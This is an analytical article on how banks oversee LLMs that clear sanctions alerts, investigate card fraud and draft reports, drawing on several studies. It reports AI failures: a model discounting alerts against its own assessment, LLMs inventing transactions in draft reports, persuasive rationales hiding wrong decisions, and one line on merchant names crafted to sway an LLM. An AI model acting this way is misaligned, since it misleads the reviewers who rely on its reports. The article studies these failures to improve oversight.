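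According to ANI, McKinsey says one way to cut costs is to check samples of outputs instead of every output, but warns that in regulated work this is a decision about compliance and risk as well as efficiency. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that a bank should be able to explain which risk each human checkpoint controls. He adds that a checkpoint may be needed for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes.

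To decide whether a checkpoint is worth its cost, a bank needs to know how much it spends per error caught. The cautious reviewer in the example of 10,000 alerts checks 9,000 closures and finds five missed cases. At five minutes per alert and an assumed $60 an hour, her checks cost $45,000, or $9,000 per missed case. Her needless escalations take another 900 to 3,600 hours, which cost $54,000 to $216,000 and raise the total to about $20,000 to $52,000 per missed case. More than half of the money goes on these escalations, so the bank might save more by helping her recognise harmless alerts than by having her check fewer closures.

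## A test of language models that clear sanctions alerts

Monzo and Starling have not published how often their systems let a true case through, but at least one public study counts such misses for sanctions alerts. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested three LLMs as level-1 analysts, who discount or escalate each alert on a customer whose name resembles one on a sanctions list. Huyut works for a Turkish bank, Kuveyt Türk, and is also affiliated with İstanbul Bilgi University, but he used no bank's data. He pre-registered the study, fixing his hypotheses and tests before running any model on the study data, so he could not pick the flattering ones afterwards.

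The study included no human reviewers, so it shows which mistakes reviewers would have to catch but not whether they would catch them. Anyone can repeat it, which is an advantage over earlier work. The most similar earlier study, *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (2025), describes an LLM agent that judges watchlist hits for TikTok Pay with guidance from human experts. Huyut points out that it uses proprietary data and has no fixed written policy.

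### From two sanctions lists to 12,200 customers

The watch list has 7,103 entries for individuals on the UK and EU sanctions lists. Some people are on both, so the entries cover 5,296 people. Huyut used these to generate 12,200 synthetic customers, of whom 1,200 are listed people under names that a Turkish bank might have on file. A sixth of them have the exact listed name. The others have an alias, a Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name (Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman), a Turkish romanisation of a Cyrillic name, a changed word order or missing part, or typing errors. Half have a date of birth that matches the list, and half have a small discrepancy, such as a swapped day and month or a year that is off by one.

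The other 11,000 customers are harmless. Some are namesakes of listed persons, with birth dates at least five years from any on the list. Others, called "near-name" customers, share a listed person's date of birth but have a different, similar-looking family name. The rest represent the general population.

Software then compares each customer's name with the names on the list. It uses fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two strings of letters are, and raises an alert when the score reaches 85 out of 100. This produced 5,823 alerts. A second version of the screen also uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to names so that similar names get similar numbers. This version produced 7,383 alerts.

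A written policy of 291 words sets out when level 1 may discount an alert. Level 1 needs clear evidence that the customer is not the listed person, either a date of birth that conflicts with every listed date or a name that is different from every listed name and alias. Small date discrepancies and spelling variants do not count, and neither does a different nationality on its own. All other alerts go to level 2.

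Three simple rules serve as baselines. One escalates every alert, and another escalates an alert only if the dates of birth match exactly. The third, the policy rule, discounts an alert if the dates conflict under the policy and otherwise escalates it if the fuzzy score is at least 85. Every alert from the fuzzy screen scores at least 85, so the policy rule's decision on those alerts depends only on the dates.

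The three LLMs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash Next and Gemma 4 31B, are open-weight models, which a bank can download and run itself. Huyut chose them because Turkish banks must keep their information systems in the country. For each alert, a model received the policy, the customer's record and the full list entry. It returned separate assessments of the name and the date, a decision and a reason.

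### The two errors side by side

The table gives the results for the fuzzy screen alone. It shows misses as a share of the 1,117 listed persons who had raised an alert on their own entry.

| Method | Listed persons missed | Harmless customers sent to level 2, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 0% | 135.5 |
| Escalate exact date matches only | 49.1% | 24.4 |
| Policy rule | 1.8% | 24.4 |
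| DeepSeek | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| Qwen | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| Gemma | 1.5% | 0.6 |

The policy rule's 1.8% comes entirely from a mistake in the test data. Without that mistake, the rule misses nobody.

Comparing dates under the policy, which requires no LLM, cuts the number of harmless customers sent to level 2 from 135.5 to 24.4 per 1,000. The LLMs cut it by a further 7.5 to 23.8 per 1,000 because they can also judge names. The policy rule has to escalate the near-name customers because their dates match, but an LLM can recognise that the family name is different.

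This extra saving is probably smaller in a real bank. Huyut gave every near-name customer the birth date of the listed person, but two people with similar names seldom share a birth date. Comparing dates would therefore clear most such customers. The LLMs would help more with list entries that give only a year of birth. The study compares the LLMs with rules, not with human analysts, who can also tell two family names apart. It remains unknown how much level-2 work an LLM would save a bank that employs such analysts.

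Whether a model is better than a policy rule that misses nobody depends on how much worse it is to miss a listed person than to escalate a harmless customer. Compared with that rule, Gemma missed 17 listed persons and spared level 2 from investigating 291 harmless customers, or about 17 for each person missed. But about 40% of the customers with alerts in this test were listed persons, far more than any bank would see. If only one in 100 were, Gemma would avoid about 1,120 needless escalations per missed person at the same error rates, Qwen 580 and DeepSeek 290. In that case, a bank should prefer Gemma to the policy rule only if missing a listed person does less damage than 1,120 needless escalations.

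A British case gives an idea of the damage a miss can do. The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the part of the UK Treasury that enforces financial sanctions, fined Bank of Scotland £160,000 for processing 24 payments, worth about £77,000, on a sanctioned customer's account (OFSI, *Imposition of Monetary Penalty*, 2026). The fine would have been £320,000 if the bank had not reported the breach itself. If a needless escalation takes two to eight hours, at an assumed £50 an hour, £160,000 would cover the cost of 400 to 1,600 of them. At that ratio, DeepSeek would not be worth using, but the other two models might be. The comparison is rough because many misses never lead to a fine, and the fine leaves out the harm done when the money reaches a sanctioned person.

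A single accuracy score hides this trade-off. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) tested a rule-based matcher and several LLMs on pairs of records that analysts had labelled as referring to the same entity, such as a person or company, or to different ones. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of declared matches that are real) with recall (the share of real matches that the system finds). The best LLM scored 99.0%. The rule-based matcher scored 91.3%, mostly because it declared too many matches, though it found 99.4% of the real ones.

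In the same study, an automatic method for improving prompts raised the F1 of a small DeepSeek model from 97.8% to 98.2%. The model's precision rose, but the share of real matches it missed tripled, from 0.7% to 2.1%. A sanctions officer might well prefer the old prompt despite its lower F1.

### Why each model missed listed persons

Huyut sorted the misses by what the model had written about the customer. The counts exclude the customers that were built incorrectly and cover the remaining 1,097 listed persons.

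| Model | Missed | Assessed the dates as conflicting | Assessed the name as different | Discounted despite its own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 21 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen | 24 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Gemma | 17 | 6 | 11 | 0 |

Of DeepSeek's 21 misses, 20 involved a small date discrepancy that the policy says does not count. For example, if the list has 4 July 1970 and the customer's record has 7 April 1970, the policy allows for the swapped day and month, but DeepSeek sometimes classified such pairs as conflicts. All three models assessed the date correctly in 98.3% to 98.5% of alerts, whereas a few lines of ordinary code get it right every time.

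Most of Gemma's errors involved names. It treated variants with a different word order or a typing error as different names, although under the policy they count as the same name. This tendency may also be why it cleared nearly all the near-name customers.

Qwen's misses are the most problematic for a human approver. In 17 of 24 cases, it correctly assessed the name as a variant and the date as compatible, but then discounted the alert when the policy required escalation. Huyut does not explain why. An analyst who reads the reason and finds it sound could easily approve the decision without noticing that it contradicts the reason.

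Software could catch this mistake just by checking whether the decision follows from the two assessments. Huyut also proposes that the model judge only the name and no longer compare the dates. If these two changes had turned every miss they address into an escalation, Qwen would have missed one listed person, DeepSeek three and Gemma eleven. But Huyut did not test the changes together, and fixes chosen after looking at one set of errors tend to work better on that set than on new cases.

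### Twenty-one wrongly built customers

In his safety test, Huyut checked whether each model was non-inferior to the policy rule, meaning that its miss rate was at most slightly higher. He had set the margin at two percentage points, so a model would pass if the whole 95% confidence interval for its miss rate minus the rule's lay below two points. All three passed. DeepSeek, for example, missed 21 listed persons and the rule missed 20, a difference of 0.1 points with an interval from −1.1 to +1.3.

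The rule's 20 misses were unexpected because none of the listed customers was supposed to have a conflicting date of birth. After the analysis, Huyut traced them to one branch of the code that generated the customers. To create a small discrepancy, the code sometimes changed one digit of the day of birth. If the result was day 0 or a day above 28, the code used 18 instead. Someone listed as born on 30 March could therefore become a customer born on 18 March, which the policy treats as a conflict. This happened to 21 customers, 20 of whom had raised an alert.

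The policy rule discounted all 20, as the policy prescribes, and the test counted these as misses. DeepSeek and Gemma escalated all 20 and Qwen escalated 19. These escalations went against the policy, but the test counted them as successes, which is how the models caught up with the rule.

Without the faulty customers, the rule misses nobody, while DeepSeek still misses 21 people. The difference becomes 1.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.9, so DeepSeek fails. Qwen and Gemma also fail, with upper limits of 3.2 and 2.5 points. All three miss more listed persons than the rule does, since the lower ends of their intervals are above zero, but the results do not prove that any of them is more than two points worse.

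Only 0.17% of the customers were faulty, but they reversed the conclusion. Misses are so rare that each method had only about 20, which a handful of faulty cases can outweigh. Huyut could have found the error earlier, because two faulty customers in his pilot had given the rule a miss rate of 1.8%, but he did not look into it. He also states that Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the experiment's code and that he reviewed all of it, so his review did not catch the faulty branch.

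He found the mistake only because he had included a baseline designed so that it could not miss anyone. A bank can include such a baseline in its own tests and investigate every error it makes before looking at the models' results. Pre-registration also helped, because it meant he had to report the original result next to the corrected one. He did not rebuild the 21 customers or run the models again, so the corrected figures come from an analysis he had not planned.

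Running the models took 15.8 million tokens in total, which would cost about $16 at an assumed price of $1 per million. Most of the effort in a test like this goes into writing the policy, generating the customers and making sure the answer key is right.

### Three hundred true cases

Huyut could generate as many listed persons as he needed, but a bank that tests a model on its own past alerts has to find listed persons among those alerts, and it needs more of them than one might expect.

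The 3/*q* rule for audits without an error applies here too. If the model misses no true cases in a test, the bank needs about 300 true cases to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. The exact formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which deals with medical trials, gives 299. Harmless alerts don't count towards this number, because clearing one is not a miss. If one alert in 100 is true, the bank needs about 30,000 labelled alerts. Relabelling them from scratch would take 2,500 to 5,000 hours at Sanction Scanner's five to ten minutes per alert. To show a miss rate below 0.1%, the bank would need ten times as many alerts.

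Even a model with a real miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of passing this test, which requires no misses in 299 true cases. A test that allows one miss needs about 473 true cases, and one that allows two needs about 628.

Labelling errors also distort the measured miss rate. If analysts wrongly mark one harmless alert in 1,000 as true, a set of 30,000 alerts will contain about 30 mislabelled alerts alongside the 300 real cases. A model that correctly cleared those 30 would seem to miss 9% of true cases.

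Most firms have far fewer than 300 true cases. In the FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), 95% of the firms with automated or repeat screening had not identified any true match among their clients since 2022. Many of these firms are much smaller than a high-street bank, but a backtesting harness like Monzo's cannot supply cases that a bank never found, so most banks will have to write synthetic ones for sanctions. A bank could sensibly measure needless escalations on real alerts, which are nearly all harmless, and misses on synthetic alerts.

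Huyut used rules to generate the synthetic customers' name variants, and real customers' names and typing errors will differ. A person who wants to evade sanctions may also give a false date of birth, and the policy rule would then clear them. No listed customer in the test was meant to have a false date of birth, so the rule looks safer than it would be in practice.

### The names that the screen never found

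The LLMs missed 17 to 25 of the 1,200 listed customers in the full test. The fuzzy screen had already missed 83. The screen found every exact name, alias and name with a changed word order. It found 69% of the 200 Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names and 90.5% of the 200 Turkish romanisations of Cyrillic names. The other 31% of the Arabic-origin names raised no alert on the right entry, so no model or analyst compared these customers with that entry.

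Embeddings raised the two figures to 74% and 96%. They found 22 more listed people in all, but also raised the number of harmless customers with alerts from 135.5 to 176.6 per 1,000. An LLM can make this wider screening practical. With the additional alerts, Gemma still sent only 0.6 harmless customers per 1,000 to level 2.

Regulators have found the same weakness in working systems. In the FCA's tests, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight, systems identified the right sanctioned party in 90% of exact-match alerts but only 75% of those where the name had a slightly different form. *Sanctions Screening Regulatory Requirements in 2026* (2026), by AML Analytics, which sells such tests, reports that Arabic names also caused difficulty when the United Arab Emirates' Capital Market Authority tested 46 systems. The Bank of Scotland case also began with a variant spelling. The customer's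 passport spelled the name with a few characters changed, which OFSI calls common equivalents in translation from Russian, and the sanctions screen raised no alert.

An LLM could in principle do the screening itself. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a study from the US Federal Reserve, compared LLMs with fuzzy matching. On average, the LLMs produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the true matches. However, the test covered only organisation names and street addresses. Allen and Hatfield left out personal names because sanctions lists contain so many phonetic transliterations of them, which is where Huyut's screen failed.

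LLMs are also slow. Allen and Hatfield measured an average of 0.45 seconds per pair. At that speed, comparing Huyut's 12,200 customers with all 7,103 entries one pair at a time would take about 450 days. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade, in which fuzzy matching settles the clear cases and an LLM checks only the pairs with scores in between. This cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy. However, if a true match has a low enough fuzzy score, the cascade rules it out before it reaches the LLM.

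### Checking the discounts

Huyut concludes that a bank should draw its human review sample from the model's discounts rather than its escalations. Escalations already get a second review at level 2, and the FCA found that poor alert management had led to falsely discounted matches. Human review of discounts may also matter under an EU rule that, from July 2027, requires meaningful human intervention in some automated decisions about customers.

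But most of the saving also comes from the alerts Gemma discounts. OpenSanctions, which compiles sanctions data, describes the hope behind these tools in *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), which is that false positives cost little if no human has to read them. If 10,000 customers had alerts and 100 of them were listed persons, Gemma would discount about 9,860 at the error rates in Huyut's test, including one or two listed persons. An analyst who checked all of these would repeat nearly the whole level-1 job, and the bank would save only any level-2 work that Gemma's name judgements made unnecessary.

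Checking a random tenth of the discounts would save most of that time but leave about nine in ten misses uncaught. The bank would also learn little about the miss rate, as with any small random check for rare errors.

The bank can do better if it applies a date rule before the LLM, as Huyut suggests. Of the 9,900 harmless customers, the rule would clear about 8,100 because their dates conflict, and nobody would need to check the arithmetic. The LLM would then judge the names of the remaining 1,900 or so customers. If it judged them as Gemma did in the test, it would discount about 1,740, including one listed person. A person would need 145 to 290 hours to check all of these at five to ten minutes each, while sending them to level 2 would take at least 3,500 hours. The bank would therefore still save most of that time.

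But the analyst would have to find one listed person among about 1,740 discounts, each with a plausible reason attached, and Huyut's test does not show how often she would succeed. At Bank of Scotland, a separate check for politically exposed persons, such as politicians and senior officials, led a reviewer to examine the customer two weeks after the account opened. According to OFSI, the reviewer's search showed that the customer was a sanctioned person. The reviewer then concluded that both the UK and the EU had removed the customer from their lists, when only the EU had. The account stayed open for another four days and received £75,000 in that time.

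## Fraud investigators who read a model's case report

An analyst who reviews a sanctions alert compares one customer's details with one list entry, so she can easily check everything the model was given. In a suspected card fraud case, the evidence is spread across months of purchases, and someone has to choose which ones to examine. If an LLM chooses them and writes a report, the investigator who approves its recommendation reads only about the purchases it chose.

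*FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) describes the Fraud Investigation Assistant (FIA), a system from Ben-Gurion University in Israel that investigates alerts on credit-card transactions and writes up the evidence for a fraud analyst. FIA is one of the most detailed published systems of this kind.

### How the assistant builds a case

FIA consists of five LLM agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. One of them, the Orchestrator, plans the investigation. At the start it receives only the details of the suspicious transaction, and it then goes through the following steps several times:

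1. The Orchestrator decides what to examine next, given the evidence so far.
2. The Coding Agent writes a program that pulls the relevant transactions from the database and usually draws a chart or map. If the program fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again.
3. The Vision Agent looks for trends, clusters and outliers in the picture.
4. The Orchestrator adds the findings to the case. It stops when no further line of inquiry seems likely to change its assessment.

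Suppose someone used a card 500 miles from the cardholder's home. The Orchestrator requests the locations where the card was used in the past week, and the Coding Agent maps those purchases. The Vision Agent identifies two clusters, one near her home and one near the suspicious purchase. She may be travelling, or a thief may be using her card details in another city, so the Orchestrator starts another round to examine both places.

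An investigation took six to seven rounds on average. Afterwards, the Report-Generating Agent writes an account of every step and its evidence. It then condenses this into a shorter report containing the evidence it rates most important for judging the transaction, and the analyst receives only this shorter report. The fifth agent, the Detective, reads the report and classifies the transaction as fraudulent or legitimate.

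FIA therefore both summarises and recommends. The LLM selects evidence twice, first when the Orchestrator chooses what to look up and again when the Report-Generating Agent shortens the account. An analyst who had the full account could find what the report left out, but she would have to query the database herself to find what the Orchestrator did not look up.

### Testing the reports without investigators

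Shuster and colleagues tested FIA on two synthetic datasets of card transactions, Sparkov and CCTD, in which the true answers are known. They first had to delete the word "fraud" from the merchants' names in Sparkov, because the LLM could have read the answer there.

The researchers took 250 fraudulent and 250 legitimate transactions from each dataset and had the Detective classify them based on the reports. The counts in this table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

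| Dataset and version | Frauds missed, of 250 | Legitimate transactions called fraud, of 250 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparkov, without Vision Agent | 6 | 8 | 97.2% |
| Sparkov, with Vision Agent | 4 | 6 | 98.0% |
| CCTD, without Vision Agent | 4 | 7 | 97.8% |
| CCTD, with Vision Agent | 2 | 3 | 99.0% |

These results would look worse at a bank, where far fewer than half of all alerts are fraud. If 50 of 1,000 alerts were fraud and the error rates stayed the same, the Sparkov version with the Vision Agent would find about 49 of them but also label about 23 legitimate transactions as fraud. Nearly a third of its fraud labels would be wrong. The legitimate transactions in the test were also a random sample, so most were probably ordinary purchases that would never have raised an alert.

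A further test was closer to how a bank might use FIA. A predictive model called FraudGT scored about half a million transactions in each dataset, and FIA investigated the 1,500 closest to the threshold between fraudulent and legitimate. The Detective's verdict then replaced FraudGT's. This raised F1 by 8.7% to 8.8%. The share of frauds found rose from 68.0% to 74.3% on Sparkov and from 68.7% to 79.0% on CCTD. FIA did not investigate most of the remaining frauds because their scores were too far below the threshold.

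With the Vision Agent, one investigation used 205,000 to 250,000 input tokens on average, which would cost 20 to 25 cents at an assumed $1 per million. That is cheap compared with an investigator's time. But the Detective decided alone in this test, with no human investigator, so the gain in F1 doesn't show whether a person would have improved or worsened the decisions.

No investigator judged the evidence either. Shuster and colleagues had no in-house fraud expert, so they used two other LLMs, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate each piece of evidence. The LLMs rated all of it as relevant and consistent with the rest of the case. They rated about 72% as having a strong effect on how suspicious the transaction looked, and 65% to 76% as adding something new.

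The LLMs rated the full account, but the analyst gets the shorter report, so the ratings cannot show whether the Report-Generating Agent dropped something important. The Detective did read the shorter report, but how accurate it was is only a partial check. If the investigation reached the wrong conclusion and the report contains only evidence for it, the Detective will probably agree, and these are the cases in which an analyst would most need the missing evidence.

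Gabani also points out that nobody has tested FIA (which the survey covers under its earlier name, the FAA Framework) against an adversary. The deleted word in the merchants' names suggests one way to attack it, in which a fraudulent merchant could choose a name that influences the LLM reading it.

### Sending disagreements to a person

A bank that cannot have a person read every report needs a rule for choosing which ones to review. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) tried using disagreement between a predictive model and an LLM agent as that rule, with data from PaySim, a simulator of mobile-money payments.

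The predictive model gives each payment a fraud score between 0 and 1, and scores of 0.5 or higher count as fraud. Payments that score between 0.2 and 0.8 go to the agent, which runs on Llama 3.3 70B, an LLM from 2024. The agent can look up the payment's details, the score and the five features that influenced the score most, the accounts' links to other accounts, and how closely the payment resembles known frauds and known legitimate payments. It then answers "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and gives its reasons.

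Under Sharma's rule, a case goes to a person if the agent escalates it or if the agent's verdict contradicts a fairly confident predictive model (a score of at most 0.35 or at least 0.65). In all other cases, the agent's verdict stands.

In one case, someone withdrew 411,566.70 through an account that had received money from nine different senders. The predictive model gave it a score of 0.677. The agent called this score "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that the nine senders could be suspicious. The payment was fraudulent, but the agent still answered "not fraud" because the payment resembled a known legitimate payment more closely than a known fraud. Since the score was above 0.65, the rule sent the case to a person.

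Sharma tested the agent on 60 payments, half of them fraudulent. The predictive model classified 43 correctly and the agent only 39. Sharma's counts allow a breakdown of all 60:

| Predictive model | Agent | Cases | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 37 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 2 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | 2 |

The rule found none of the predictive model's 17 errors. In 15 of them the agent made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement. The agent corrected the other two itself. In both cases that went to a person, the agent had introduced the error.

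Even if the reviewer had decided both cases correctly, the whole arrangement would have got 41 of 60 right, two fewer than the predictive model alone. Sending all eight disagreements to a perfect reviewer would have raised this to 45, but the 15 shared errors would have remained.

Disagreement can reveal an error only if the two models fail on different cases. If the agent had been right 65% of the time regardless of whether the predictive model was right, it would have contradicted about 11 of the 17 errors, but it contradicted two. Sharma attributes this to a lack of independent evidence, because all the agent's tools drew on the same predictive model and the same data. A bank could instead give the agent information the predictive model doesn't have, such as the customer's own description of the payment, which Monzo's LLM reads.

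The agent never escalated a case, so relying on it to ask for help would have sent no cases to a human. It also wrote a coherent rationale for each of the six correct decisions it overturned, so a reviewer could not have told good changes from bad ones by the quality of the rationale. The test was small, used a single run of an older LLM, and Sharma designed the rule after looking at the same 60 cases. A newer LLM might do better, but it would still lack independent evidence.

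Research outside banking also supports letting an LLM gather evidence without giving it the verdict. In *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery*, Palma, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied hijacked advertising accounts at Meta. On 397 hard cases, their agent found 92% of the hijacked accounts, but only 25% of the accounts it flagged were hijacked. They then kept the agent's evidence but replaced its verdict with one from learned rules and a probability model. This reduced wrong accusations from 138 to 41, but it also reduced the share of hijacked accounts found to 66%. Trained human reviewers judging the same cases separately found 52%.

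### What fraud analysts did with scores and explanations

Two experiments measured how a model's output affects the judgement of professional fraud analysts, but they tested a predictive model rather than a language model, and its explanations were short lists of features. In both, the analysts reviewed purchases at a large online retailer that could not be approved or rejected automatically because their scores were too uncertain.

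Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three analysts approve or decline purchases. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation. The explanation listed the six features that had moved the score most, in red if they made fraud more likely and in green if they made it less likely. Three standard methods (LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter) generated the lists.

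The score made the analysts faster but much less accurate. Explanations seemed to recover part of the lost accuracy, although the difference from the score alone was not statistically significant.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, using purchases the analysts had not seen before, and came to a different conclusion (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2022).

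| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per decision, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per decision, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 43.0–50.3 | 80.9–83.2% | 57.7–67.3 |

In the follow-up, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Explanations slowed them down again and did not improve their decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues also tried fake explanations, made of random features or irrelevant details such as the last digits of an internet address. The analysts decided about as well with these as with the real ones.

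The two experiments probably reached different conclusions mainly because the share of fraud differed. Jesus and colleagues selected purchases so that half were fraudulent, while the follow-up kept the real share among purchases sent for review, which was 15%. Analysts who expect mostly legitimate purchases will approve too many when half are fraudulent, and in the first experiment they caught only 25% to 36% of the frauds. The follow-up also used 500 purchases per condition instead of 200 or 300, and it let analysts escalate a case to a senior colleague, as they can at work.

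Accuracy is a poor measure at the real share of fraud, too. Someone who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore counted the money that wrong decisions cost the retailer. With their weights, the formula is:

share of revenue lost = (0.8 × legitimate purchases blocked + 3 × frauds approved) / (4 × all legitimate purchases)

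All amounts are in dollars. A legitimate purchase counts as four times its value because the customer is expected to spend another three times that amount later. Blocking it loses, on average, half of the purchase and a tenth of the later spending, or 0.8 times the purchase's value. Approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times its value, which is 3.75 times the loss from blocking a legitimate purchase of the same size.

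By this measure the analysts lost 9.5% with the data only, 8.9% with the score and 9.7% to 11.6% with explanations. None of the differences was statistically significant. The score had mainly stopped the analysts from blocking legitimate purchases, but they still let about half of the frauds through.

Much of the time saved also came from fewer escalations. Amarasinghe and colleagues added 600 seconds for each one, and the score cut escalations from 5.9% of purchases to 2.2%. The drop in escalations accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per decision, so the analysts' own work got only about six seconds faster per decision.

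Explanations did make the analysts more confident. They were sure of their decision 12% of the time with only the data, 24% with the score and 27% to 36% with explanations. If a bank had asked the analysts whether the explanations helped, it might well have decided to keep the explanations.

Three analysts are too few to represent the profession. They also went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the differences. An LLM's report can do more than list features, for instance by describing how several payments are related, so it could help or mislead analysts more than these explanations did.

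### Written narratives in use

At least one bank already gives its analysts such reports on live alerts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC in Singapore that looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive money stolen from fraud victims and quickly pass it on. A predictive model scores each customer on 280 features. The SHAP method then picks the ten that most influenced the score, and an LLM turns them into a list of red flags with reasons. The LLM must name the features behind each red flag and may not cite anything else.

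Analysts confirmed mules in 89% of the new system's alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules. Alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month, so confirmed mules rose from about 129 to 269. Most of this gain probably comes from the predictive model, which chooses the alerts. But the analysts read the LLM's narrative before deciding, and the bank treats their decision as the truth. If a persuasive narrative led them to confirm doubtful cases, the confirmation rate would rise, and it would reach 100% if they confirmed every alert.

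Confirmed cases also become training data for the next version of the predictive model. If an analyst confirmed an innocent customer as a mule, the model would learn to flag similar customers. The bank could measure the narrative's influence by withholding it for a random half of the alerts. A second analyst, who has not seen any narrative, would then decide a sample from both halves. So far, OCBC's evidence on the narratives is feedback from analysts, who found them less tiring than charts of the features.

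Limiting what the LLM may cite reduces the risk of invented facts, but it also means that the narrative explains the score more than it explains the customer's situation. Suppose a student collects rent from five flatmates and forwards it to the landlord the same day. Her account will look a little like a money mule's, and if none of the 280 features covers the tenancy agreement, the narrative cannot mention it.

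With suspicious activity reports, the LLM has more to write and the investigator has more to check. FinCEN, the US agency that receives them, estimates that the final stages of preparing one take between 25 and 315 minutes. In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) first gave raw case data to LLMs such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 and asked for a draft. This worked for simple cases. In cases with several suspects and long transaction histories, the LLMs invented contacts and transactions, even when told not to add anything. Checking and correcting the drafts took as much time as the LLMs had saved.

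Naik and colleagues built Co-Investigator AI, which divides the work of preparing a case report. Predictive models estimate which types of crime are involved. Specialised agents then examine details such as how fast payments moved or which countries they went to. Another agent drafts the report, a separate agent checks it against the rules for such reports, and an investigator edits the result. By the developers' own assessment, the system is significantly faster and more accurate than traditional methods.

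An investigator can find what the model's draft leaves out only by going back to the case file. Her edits show how much she changes but, like the override rate, do not show how many errors she catches. To count those, a bank would have to compare her edits with a list of the errors in each draft.

### What an investigator can check in a report

Gabani's survey notes the lack of a controlled experiment on whether LLM case summaries improve reviewers' accuracy and speed, and whether they increase over-reliance. Only three of the survey's 18 fraud and investigation sources have any evidence that Gabani classes as human or user-facing. In one of these, FIA, LLMs rated the evidence. Another, an experiment in which 750 people saw LLM-written or hand-written warnings about phishing messages, tested whether ordinary users clicked, not how investigators decide. The work at OCBC and on Co-Investigator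 AI does not fill this gap, because neither compares investigators' error rates with and without the LLM's text.

Without such an experiment, there are plausible arguments for and against written reports. They can make checking quicker. An investigator who reads "three purchases in another city within an hour" and can click through to those purchases can confirm the claim in seconds, while finding them herself might have taken ten minutes. If the LLM has invented a purchase, the link leads nowhere or to the wrong record. Reports also make the LLM's reasoning visible. Sharma found out why the agent went wrong by reading its transcripts.

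The objection to these links is that they only help investigators check what the report contains. For example, FIA's report on the purchase 500 miles from home might describe the cluster of purchases around it and conclude that the cardholder is travelling, but omit that someone used the physical card near her home 20 minutes earlier. The investigator could check every link, find no mistake and approve the wrong conclusion, perhaps with more confidence than if she had read no report.

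Linked reports should improve review if LLMs mostly invent facts, but they will do little if LLMs mostly overlook facts or weigh them badly, as Sharma's agent did. Newer LLMs may well invent less than the ones Naik and colleagues first tried. If so, omissions and bad judgement would make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

A bank can make some omissions visible by setting the questions in advance. Palma and colleagues' agent works through an expert-written checklist and has to rate each type of evidence as benign, inconclusive or suspicious. For card fraud, the checklist could include whether anyone used the card in two distant places within a short time. Ordinary code could check this for every alert and show the result next to the report, even if the LLM had not checked it. Fixed questions would not help with evidence that nobody anticipated, which is where an LLM's freedom to investigate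 is most useful.

An experiment could separate the two arguments by giving one group of investigators the case file alone, a second the file and a report without links, and a third the file and a report with links. Some reports would contain an invented transaction and others would leave out a decisive one. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between error-catch rates of 30% and 50%, each group would have to review about 93 faulty cases of each type. Each group would need more cases if a few investigators reviewed many each, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Correct reports mixed in with the faulty ones would show how often investigators overrule a sound recommendation.

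## Language models that recommend investments to bank advisers and their clients

Several portfolios may suit the same client, so an adviser who approves a model's investment proposal often has no single right answer to check it against. The large US and Swiss banks mostly don't use LLMs to make these proposals. Their tools look up research, summarise meetings and send reminders, and the adviser decides what to recommend.

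### What four banks have deployed

Morgan Stanley's advisers have two tools that run on OpenAI's models. The Assistant answers questions from about 100,000 internal documents, and Debrief turns a recorded client meeting into notes for the client's file and a draft follow-up message. According to OpenAI's *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services*, more than 98% of adviser teams use the Assistant, and advisers review and adjust what the tools write before it becomes final. Almazora (2026) reports in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* that Koren Maranca, the bank's head of AI for wealth management, expects its next agents to "push reminders or recommendations" about clients to advisers. She also said that agents will have no autonomy over portfolio decisions.

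At UBS, agents send advisers thousands of alerts a day, for example that a client's annuity is about to mature and the money needs to be reinvested. Once the adviser approves a transaction, Almazora writes, the agents can carry out the trade and transfer the money. It is unclear whether the adviser or the agent picks the new investment. *UBS Sets New Standards In Client Advising* (2026) describes an additional nationwide tool that helps advisers prepare for and conduct client meetings.

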